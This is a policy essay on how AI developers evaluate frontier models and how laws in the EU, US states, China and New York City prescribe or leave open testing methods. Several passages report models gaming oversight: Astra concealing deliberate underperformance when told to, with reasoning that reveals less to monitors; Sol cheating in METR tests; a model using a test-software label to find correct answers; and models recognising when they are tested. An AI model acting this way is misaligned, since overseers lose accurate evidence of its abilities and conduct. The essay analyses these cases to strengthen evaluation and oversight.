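OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's actions and written reasoning. It found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's did, and that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance on a test when testers tell it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing mainly that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

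Astra's fewer flags and less revealing reasoning are measurements. OpenAI infers from the flags that Astra behaves better, but the evidence is ambiguous because a model whose misbehaviour is harder to spot would also receive fewer flags. METR raised this problem in June. It found Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

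OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, which counts in the company's favour. But some of the evidence for good behaviour is weak too. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo had limited time and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

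Even if Astra does behave better, OpenAI also had to make a value judgement about how much of its ability to monitor the model to give up for that improvement. The company says it will not accept further losses beyond "a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is well aligned, but the card gives no figure for the limit. Martino Lena argues that more evaluators or better science won't automatically settle such a case, because outside experts would still grade against standards that the providers set. Better science could show whether fewer flags mean better behaviour, but OpenAI would still have to decide how much oversight to give up for it.

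### Above one threshold and below the next

Three weeks after Astra's release, Anthropic made a similar judgement about biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, but concludes that the model has not reached CB-2, which concerns new kinds.

Anthropic's summary of its reasons relies on comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's evaluations, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

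The scores and recorded mistakes are measurements. Anthropic infers from them that a model with these weaknesses could not take an expert's place in a real weapons project. The inference is plausible, but it depends on who is using the model, since a team with some expertise could catch mistakes that would defeat a novice. Calling a weakness "disqualifying" is also a value judgement about how serious it must be before a company may rule the danger out.

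Comparing a new model with an earlier one is efficient when little has changed, but it repeats any errors made in assessing the earlier model. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason. Small differences also add up. If each of ten successive models were 5 per cent better than the last, the tenth would be 63 per cent better than the original model, but comparing each model only with its predecessor would never reveal a large change. Anthropic reduces this risk by also checking for particular weaknesses.

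Anthropic's finding on AI research is even harder to verify. The company reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. To judge this, it has to estimate how fast its staff would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The company adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion.

### Acceptable risk and safety margins

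The European Code of Practice requires signatories to define in advance their criteria for accepting a model's risks. They normally divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must justify their criteria and may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet them. The Code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie, and Martino Lena notes that it also leaves providers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

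Signatories must also add a safety margin, which means acting before the evidence shows that a model has reached the dangerous level. The margin allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. Each signatory again chooses the size of its own margin.

Suppose danger begins at a true score of 60 on some test, and that measured scores vary around the true one with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that adds safeguards only at a measured score of 60 would miss a model exactly at the dangerous level half the time. Lowering the trigger to 52 would catch that model about 95 per cent of the time, but it would also raise the chance that a harmless model with a true score of 50 triggers safeguards from 2 per cent to 34 per cent. Statistics can't determine whether the extra detections are worth the false alarms.

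False positives block legitimate users' requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In September it was more cautious on cybersecurity, giving Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on the false-positive rate of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests. Anthropic chooses the margin for both a biologist whose request the model blocks and a person worried about an epidemic, though the two would probably choose differently.

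Anthropic's overall verdicts can also be hard to interpret. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour. By September the rating for Opus 5.5 was "low". Anthropic seems to explain the change in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which cites "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Raising the estimate after bad news was right, but the summary for Opus 5.5 attaches no probability to "low", so readers can't tell how far the estimate moved.

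### When a company rewords its threshold

A developer can also change a verdict by changing the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, describes how Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The earlier description focused on a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the threshold in version 3.3 of Anthropic's safety framework, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas found the change in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic called it a clarification.

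A model might give a competent team a great deal of help but be unable to replace a leading specialist. With the same test results, it would probably have reached CB-2 under the earlier description but not under the later one. Anthropic's September reasoning about Opus 5.5 depends on the later standard, because the deciding question is whether the model can substitute for human experts.

The change in threshold looks like more than a clarification, because assisting a team is ordinarily a lower bar than replacing its best expert. Still, Anthropic may have meant substitution from the start, and a more specific threshold is easier to test and leaves the company less discretion in each case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for new biological and chemical weapons, which may be the same change, and another for the automation of AI research.

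By September, Anthropic was ruling out CB-2 by pointing to particular weaknesses, which suggests that its models had come fairly close to it. Outsiders cannot tell whether test results prompted the new wording, and a finding of "below CB-2" from before the change does not mean the same as one from after it. Anthropic could make the findings easier to compare by reporting, for at least one model, what it would have concluded under the old wording. California's law requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework, but a company could argue that a change it calls a clarification isn't material.

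OpenAI changed its tests for Astra too, replacing two biology tests for the Critical threshold with three new ones. This change gives less reason for suspicion. Astra was far below the old thresholds, scoring 0 per cent on the first test, where the threshold was 30, and about 11 per cent on the second, where it was 90. OpenAI published both scores and gave specific reasons for dropping the tests. On the first, for example, some earlier versions of the model had used a label in the testing software to work out how many answers were correct.

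### Reviews of the companies' conclusions

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, read the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims. The companies usually failed to explain why results that often looked strong showed that a model was safe, especially for biological and cyber threats. OpenAI's card for Astra partly answers that complaint by giving an indicative threshold for each biology test and listing which ones the model exceeded. It does not explain how a score above or below a threshold relates to a real person's chance of making a weapon.

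Later reviews of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, focused on what a company does when its tests stop being informative. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Anthropic had set a threshold of a 100-fold speed-up on one task, and that Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with one experimental scaffold. According to the post, Anthropic then concluded that the model was below the next autonomy threshold, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on qualitative impressions. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was open about being in a "gray zone".

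Staff who use a model every day may well know more about its limits than a benchmark can show. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 people are a small sample. Even if all 16 had agreed and been a random sample of informed staff, up to about 17 per cent of such staff could still have disagreed.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic was right to release the model under the safeguards it chose, but he described the company's process as breaking down and not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. A company can make a sound decision for reasons its published results don't support, for instance because its staff know things that aren't in the report. Readers then have to trust the company's judgement, and they learn little about how well the same process would work for a more dangerous model.

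Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 describes the company's promise that, for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write reports that meet the standard for a higher research threshold. Anthropic made the promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of capability. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about a threshold, since the company accepts an extra duty without waiting for proof. It still has to exercise judgement, as in its conclusion that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

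Individual critics based these reviews on close readings of published documents and did not rerun the tests. The reviews can show that a company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. They are also selective, since critics tend to write about the passages that trouble them.

### Whether a protocol could remove the judgement

Defenders of open-ended duties can reply that a stricter protocol would not have removed any of this judgement. METR's protocol was to count cheating as failure. If its staff had followed that rule mechanically, they would have reported 11.3 hours and given readers a false impression of precision.

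A protocol can't settle how much risk is acceptable either. Suppose a company thinks that leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary ones on a harmless model. It should add the safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. For a second company that thinks the first mistake is only five times as bad, the cutoff is 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. In the earlier example, a model that passed a test with a 40 per cent detection rate still had a 13 per cent chance of being dangerous. The first company would add safeguards to that model and the second would not, even if they agreed about every test result. A regulator that set an official pass mark would also have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

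That is a good reason not to expect a test to make the decision, but a weaker reason to leave it to the developer, which bears the full commercial cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer can also favour itself more easily if it chooses the scoring rule, threshold and margin after seeing the results. It could commit to all three beforehand and label its value judgements as such, and Martino Lena's proposed public list of these decisions would encourage it to do so. If something unexpected makes the agreed rule misleading, as Sol's cheating did, the developer can still publish the result under that rule alongside the results under the alternatives.

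## Why legislators leave the method open, and what prescribed tests have done

No protocol could remove all judgement from an evaluation, but a law could specify far more of the test than the European and American laws do. The most careful argument for leaving the method open comes from Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*. Most of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and they wrote shortly after the EU passed its AI Act.

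### Principles and rules

A rule specifies exactly what people must do, such as drive no faster than 70 miles an hour. A principle, such as driving at a reasonable speed, leaves them to work out what it requires. Drivers know in advance whether they are obeying a speed limit, and a camera can check. Enforcing the principle is slower and less predictable because an officer has to decide each case separately, but the principle also covers fog and ice, which the limit does not account for.

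Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum and think each requirement should be placed on it separately. But a single evaluation duty can be specific in one respect and open in another. One of their examples of a rule is that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. This rule is specific about whether to test but leaves the method as open as a principle would. A company can prove that it tested by producing a report, but someone has to judge the report's quality to know whether the testing was any good.

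They think how specific a requirement should be at most depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. Whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail depends partly on each body's expertise and incentives, how easily it can update a requirement, and whether anyone above it can oversee its work.

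For evaluations and red-teaming, the answers to the first two questions favoured an abstract duty. Schuett and colleagues called the field "more art than science" and said that best practices did not yet exist. Their main example was elicitation, where the best technique can differ between models and a developer's own staff know which techniques work on their models. They wanted regulations and voluntary standards to stay abstract too, including the guidance NIST was then due to write under President Biden's executive order.

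They sketched three versions of the duty. The most abstract would require companies to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A slightly more specific one would name evaluations and red-teaming, and outline which capabilities to test, what role independent third parties should play and how results should be used in deployment decisions. The most specific would prescribe a detailed testing regime. Europe's Act and Code together are close to the middle version. The three American state laws don't expressly order a test, so they demand less than the middle version, which these defenders of flexibility still considered fairly abstract.

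### Flexibility with conditions

One of the two other recommendations from Schuett and colleagues was close oversight. Regulators would need investigative powers, access to information and enough discretion to correct a company's practices. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deployment, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent third parties would evaluate the models and check that companies had followed their own policies.

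They also wanted governments to urgently build up regulators' expertise until officials could judge a safety case without outside help. The requirements would probably become more rule-like as regulators learned more and good practices emerged.

Legislators have adopted the proposal's flexibility more fully than its conditions. The AI Office could not begin enforcing the European duties until August 2026, and California can do little about a weak test if the company's own framework allows it. Without oversight, the proposal loses the part meant to offset companies' incentives.

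### Seven assumptions, two years later

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them proved doubtful. The first is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This still seems right, given that Anthropic rated alignment risk more cautiously in 2026.

The second assumption, that many safety practices are new, holds better for some practices than for others. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results, so a legislator would have trouble choosing one to prescribe. The conditions for running a test are more settled, and a law could require some of the conditions already in the European Code without naming a benchmark.

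The third assumption is that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. Schuett and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train a model. Inside knowledge also helped OpenAI find the faults that had held down GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle score. But outsiders have contributed a good deal to evaluation too. AISI has worked on token budgets, and METR developed the time-horizon measure.

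Fourth, they assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Few people would dispute this, but Schuett and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether it favours principles or rules. Companies that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. Anthropic has added safeguards after worrying biology results, but it has reworded a threshold in a way that made it harder to reach, so neither approach could safely rely on the company's goodwill.

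The fifth assumption was that regulators have limited expertise and information. Governments now have more expertise than they did in 2024, but it is not always held by regulators. AISI can test frontier models to a high standard but is not a regulator. The AI Office and the American states have legal powers but have yet to show how well they can judge an evaluation.

The sixth assumption probably matters most. Schuett and colleagues think it is significantly easier to assess a company's safety practices than to specify them. That is plausible when a practice is obviously poor, but a poor evaluation can look sound. For example, an official who received only Sol's low puzzle score would have had no reason to suspect the harness.

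*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a related difficulty with a different part of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Langer, Lazar and Baum argue that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. The same would apply to model evaluation, where an assessor with no standard to cite has to prove that a better test was available, although the company knows more about the alternatives.

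The last assumption was that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. This is reasonable for the companies with more than $500 million in revenue that bear most of the duties under state laws. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty to cause more trouble for small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department.

These assumptions still support keeping particular benchmarks out of statutes. They give less support to leaving the whole method open, because the case for that depends on regulators being able to recognise a bad test.

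### Which kind of duty encourages box-ticking

Critics of open-ended AI laws blame vague duties for box-ticking, while Schuett and colleagues associate it with specific rules. They argue that specific rules tempt companies to do only what the rules list or to exploit loopholes, and cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example. They also say that principles can lead a company to do too much or too little, depending on its attitude to risk.

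Both complaints can be right, because under either a rule or a principle, a company can do something easier than what the law is meant to achieve. A rule specifies which substitute will be accepted, such as a score on a named test. Companies can propose their own under a principle, as American employers did when they offered grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

Langer and colleagues show how a checklist can fail in this way. An auditor could confirm that an AI system's overseers had been warned not to trust it too much, but those overseers might still accept its mistakes. A more informative test would measure whether they detect errors and correctly override bad decisions while monitoring the system for a set time. That would be expensive and require skilled researchers, and a result from hiring might not apply to medicine. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist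 and running such a test when the results are unclear.

A law can also prescribe a test without prescribing the product's design. Schuett and colleagues describe car crash testing as principle-based because manufacturers must meet broad safety objectives rather than follow specific procedures. But the American standard for frontal crashes prescribes the test in detail, including the instrumented dummies, and leaves much of the car's design open. An AI law could likewise prescribe how to test for a danger without dictating how developers train their models.

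Their example from nuclear power gives a better reason for caution. American regulators started with specific requirements for power plants and began moving towards principles in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. Those regulators also had an advantage that AI regulators lack, because the military had developed the technology and the government initially knew more about it than industry did.

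### How quickly a named test goes stale

Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025 with 50 mathematics problems, of which the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch had corrected the problems in between. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, and the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A law that named this test at its launch would have adopted a faulty version, and even the corrected one soon stopped distinguishing between the best models.

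OpenAI helped to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, the month the AI Act entered into force. In February 2026, the company said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's problems had also appeared in frontier models' training data.

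Faulty marking lowers a model's score and leaked problems inflate it, so nobody could correct the score without knowing the size of both effects. If the Act had relied on this benchmark, it would have depended on a test that OpenAI stopped supporting about five months before the AI Office could begin enforcing the law.

Neither benchmark tests for danger, and the effect of ageing on a safety test would depend on what a high score leads to. If a high score on a weapons test triggers safeguards, a saturated test triggers them for every new model. This errs on the side of caution, though the test no longer distinguishes between models. But leaked questions can let a dangerous model through if a high score counts as a pass, as on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

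The law's vocabulary can also go out of date. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that "general-purpose AI" was scarcely used in research before the Act gave it a fixed legal meaning, and that categories fixed too early will be hard to revise. She prefers regular revision, supported by multidisciplinary monitoring bodies. She also warns that treating systemic risk as a technical property of a model will lead companies to concentrate on technical compliance and overlook how people use the model. A prescribed model test could have the same effect, even with up-to-date questions.

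Legislators can reduce the problem by delegating the detail to a body that moves faster, but the European Code, which was drafted fairly quickly, still took about nine months. If a test chosen at the start had stayed useful for 14 months, as FrontierMath's hardest tier did, well over half of that time would have passed before the Code appeared.

### China's question banks

China has gone further than Europe or the American states in prescribing tests for generative AI, mainly for services that can influence public opinion. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks and gives figures for testing a model's answers.

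| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

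Legislators elsewhere could copy two sensible features of the standard. First, a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything, because the last test limits unnecessary refusals. The questions a model should answer include some about China's system, beliefs and history, subjects that a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely. Second, the standard calls for testers to update the question banks at least once a month, so the questions can change while the test's size and coverage stay fixed.

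It does not supply the questions, however, or specify how difficult they should be. It requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. The other 870 of the 2,000 questions can cover any of the risks. If a model gave bad answers to 15 per cent of the required 1,130 questions, it would score 85 per cent on those alone. If the provider then filled the remaining places with easy questions that the model got wrong only 1 per cent of the time, its overall score would rise to about 91 per cent, enough to pass.

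A model can also reach the overall pass mark while failing completely on some risks. Four risks with 50 questions each make up 10 per cent of a 2,000-question bank. A model could therefore fail every question about incitement to separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence, answer everything else acceptably, and still reach the 90 per cent pass mark. The separate refusal test might catch such a model, because it covers those risks too.

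Some of the checks examine only paperwork. To check whether a provider has addressed backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), an assessor looks for technical measures against them and records of their use, but the assessment method does not include testing the model for a backdoor. A detailed standard can therefore encourage the same attention to records that Michael Power criticised in auditing.

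Companies also helped write the tests that apply to them. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and state bodies. The companies' knowledge was probably useful, but Schuett and colleagues warn against delegating detail to standards bodies that industry dominates, because companies may want to keep their costs down.

The legal force of the figures varies. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China put the 90 per cent pass mark among the standard's requirements, but the question counts and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET, which published an English translation of the standard in 2026, thinks it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

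A pass gives little information about the dangers that concern European and American legislators. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, privacy breaches and commercial violations, but none names loss of control, or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A pass mark is easier to write for what a chatbot says than for what someone could do with its help, because an evaluator can read an answer and decide whether it breaks the rule.

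### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, prescribes a measurement but sets no pass mark. An employer that uses certain automated tools to select candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The central measure is the impact ratio, which for hiring decisions is usually one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under this law, the employer can publish that figure and keep using the software.

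Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

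Enforcement was weak too. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases.

A prescribed formula did not help much when employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them and officials rarely challenged them. The AI laws partly avoid the first problem, because training compute is a clearer trigger than a judgement about human discretion, but they would still need officials who check.

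### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Until 2017, new cars in Europe had to pass a laboratory test lasting about 20 minutes, with speeds set in advance. Every manufacturer faced the same test, and buyers could compare the results. Engineers could also prepare for it, for example by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures, and much of this was legal.

The official figures gradually became a worse guide to emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated in its 2018 update of *From Laboratory to Road* that real carbon dioxide emissions from new cars were about 8 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 39 per cent above it in 2017. If official emissions had fallen by 30 per cent over that period, real emissions would have fallen by only about 10 per cent, and most of the apparent improvement would have occurred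 only in the test.

Volkswagen cheated outright by installing software in diesel cars that detected the laboratory test and reduced the emission controls at other times. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on American roads. The scandal is a fair warning about prescribed tests, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but the way it was discovered also supports having them. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars with portable measuring equipment and compared the results with a numerical legal limit. If the law had only required Volkswagen to design and carry out a suitable evaluation, outsiders would have had no agreed figure to show a breach.

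Europe responded by changing the test. From September 2017, new types of car also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, and a more realistic laboratory procedure began to replace the old one. These changes helped, but a gap remains. In 2024 the European Commission reported data from fuel-consumption meters in cars registered in 2021. It found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more carbon dioxide in real use than in the official test, and that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure.

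Volkswagen had to program its cars to recognise the test, but a language model may learn to recognise one without anyone intending it. The model would have more opportunity to learn to recognise a fixed public test than one that varied.

### The value of a weak minimum

Critics of open-ended duties can accept most of these objections and still want a prescribed minimum. Even if a common test is weak and somewhat dated, readers can compare results when every developer runs it under the same conditions, and a regulator can prove that a company skipped it. If the law only requires suitable methods, the regulator might need experts to argue about what was suitable.

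NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, supports requiring independent evaluations where the risk warrants them. The agency argued that they would provide a check on false claims and encourage stronger evaluation systems. It acknowledged the objections that standards were scarce and that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. The scarcity of standards is partly a reason to require evaluations, since companies have little incentive to agree on a method if they don't have to use one.

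Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. NTIA cites an estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A $500,000 audit would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the state laws' $500 million revenue cutoff.

A minimum testing requirement would matter most where nobody can block a release over a bad result, because developers then have little to gain from an informative test. Even a compulsory test that detected only 40 per cent of dangerous models would be modest progress, and developers could not avoid it by choosing an easier one.

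The main risk of a compulsory minimum test is that careful developers will treat it as sufficient. Suppose there are 400 dangerous models, half from developers whose tests detect nothing and half from careful developers whose tests detect 90 per cent of dangerous models. Without a minimum, 220 dangerous models pass. A compulsory test that detects 40 per cent would reduce the number to 140 if the careful developers kept their own tests, but 240 would pass if they all switched to the minimum. The minimum would still help as long as fewer than four in five of them switched.

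The legal effect of passing a prescribed test therefore matters a great deal. Meeting a European harmonised standard would give a developer a presumption of conformity, and the developer might then see little reason to do more. Adding a minimum test to the open-ended duty would be safer than replacing the duty with one, because the developer would have to run the common test and also look for dangers it could miss.

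### When specificity helps

Schuett and colleagues vary the level of detail between requirements, but it could also vary within a single evaluation. The requirements for a fair test are reasonably clear. Evaluators should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, provide the tools its users will have, run enough attempts, and keep records. A regulator could turn these into rules now, because they should still be useful for the next model. The questions and tasks need to change more often, and a legislature is poorly placed to choose them.

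Ideally, someone other than the developer should write at least some of those tasks and keep them secret until the test. The Chinese standard has a schedule for renewing its questions but lets a provider assemble its own bank. Europe's road tests are harder to prepare for because traffic and weather vary. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by fixing the coverage and sample size in advance, then drawing fresh tasks from a collection the developer hadn't seen. Writing the tasks would require specialists, especially in biology and cybersecurity, and so would take up some of the regulatory capacity that Schuett and colleagues wanted governments to build.

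A fixed pass mark is harder to justify. Researchers could measure on the road what car tests measured in the laboratory, so they discovered when the laboratory results had become misleading. No one can safely measure how often a model would help someone cause an epidemic, so a prescribed score for that danger could become misleading for years before anyone had the evidence to correct it. With refusals, or hacking tasks in a realistic practice network, evaluators can see more directly whether the model did what the regulator is worried about, so an official threshold would be easier to check and revise.

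## Making the developer's choices visible

A law can let developers choose how to test and still require them to state what they did and defend it. Such a rule can help readers judge how weak a test was, though it doesn't make the test stronger. It can also help careful developers, who otherwise get little credit for good tests because outsiders can't tell them from poor ones. The rule works only if a company that tested badly would find the required statement hard to write.

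### Declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart make the most demanding proposal. Where regulation relies on evaluations, they want it to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind them, with third-party experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, the developer would have to justify three assumptions: that the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators brought out the model's full abilities.

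A reader could challenge each of these with evidence. A virologist could name a route to harm that the company overlooked, and another evaluator could raise the model's score with a better harness, as OpenAI did when it investigated Sol's puzzle results.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for claims about future models. Developers often plan to watch for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when those precursors appear. The plan fails if both abilities appear between two tests. Suppose a company tests its model each time training compute doubles. If the precursor appears after a 20 per cent increase and the dangerous ability after an 80 per cent increase, the next test will come too late. Barnett and Thiergart say no method can predict how large the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability will be, or even whether there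 will be one, so developers cannot yet justify relying on it.

They would also halt development if a company provided no list or if its justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They think several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would probably stop frontier development at once. Many people who favour disclosure would not accept that.

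A regulator could still adopt the disclosure requirement alone and let companies proceed as long as they state the gaps. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running even when the assumptions can't be justified, provided nobody uses the results to argue that a system is safe. But without the threat of a halt, the list could soon become boilerplate. "We consulted leading experts and consider our threat modelling comprehensive" could be written about any model by any company. A more useful justification would include the routes the experts raised, which of them the company didn't test, and why.

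### Reasons kept on file

Signatories of the European Code already have to record some of their reasons. Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a detailed description of each model's evaluations, including the results and strategies. Signatories must keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also track the key decisions in their risk assessment. If they rely on a particular method to comply with the Code, they need a justification for choosing it.

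An official could use these records to ask why a company chose one test over another. A good justification would discuss the stronger tests that the company rejected, but the measure doesn't expressly require this. A company might only need to write "We selected this benchmark because it is widely used in the industry", because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept.

Signatories may also keep their reasons in separate files and compile them only when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork, but it lets a company build its defence after learning what the official is interested in. El Filali and Bedar warn that without traceable evaluation records, accountability declines into "informal judgment and retrospective justification". The AI Office could make this harder by asking for the dated originals.

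The public sees much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore be the only reader able to challenge a justification.

California requires developers to justify only material changes to a framework, but the Code has no exception for minor edits. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog explaining how and why. Anthropic would therefore have to explain its rewording of the CB-2 threshold even if it regarded the change as a clarification.

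### A public list of judgement calls

Under Measure 10.1, the company still chooses which of its decisions were important enough to record. In November 2026, Martino Lena proposed changing that in the next revision of the Code. The AI Office would maintain a public taxonomy of the steps at which a developer has to make a value judgement, which could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would place each of their decisions in this taxonomy and give the principles behind that decision, but they would remain free to decide as they liked.

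One entry might cover how to count refusals in a test of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI would enter that it counts them as correct, and why. If another company excluded refusals, officials would see the difference and could ask about it. At present they would have to find both choices in long technical documents, where neither company has to label them as value judgements. Martino Lena points out that the AI Office could draft a first version from documents companies have already published.

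The taxonomy would make companies easier to compare, but she doesn't want regulators to set a standard for the justifications, so a company could write "we balanced the risks of over- and underestimation" under every heading. Comparison would expose an outlier, but if all the companies made the same lenient choice, it might look like normal practice. A taxonomy written in advance would also miss some decisions. Before METR tested Sol, few people would have thought to ask how a company scores cheating, so the taxonomy would need room for choices nobody expected.

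### Checklists for published reports

Reporting standards specify which details developers should publish about a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for evaluations of chemical and biological risk. Its three lead authors independently expanded a colleague's earlier checklist, adding items to address common shortcomings in recent model reports and to cover details they thought a reader would need. They then revised it with advice from specialists in transparency standards, evaluation design, and chemical and biological misuse. A reader can score a report by giving it one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

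The grades are most informative when read one criterion at a time. On a hypothetical checklist of 20 criteria, a report that partly satisfied all of them, for half a point each, would score 10. A report that fully satisfied ten and ignored the rest would also score 10, even if the ten it ignored included everything about elicitation.

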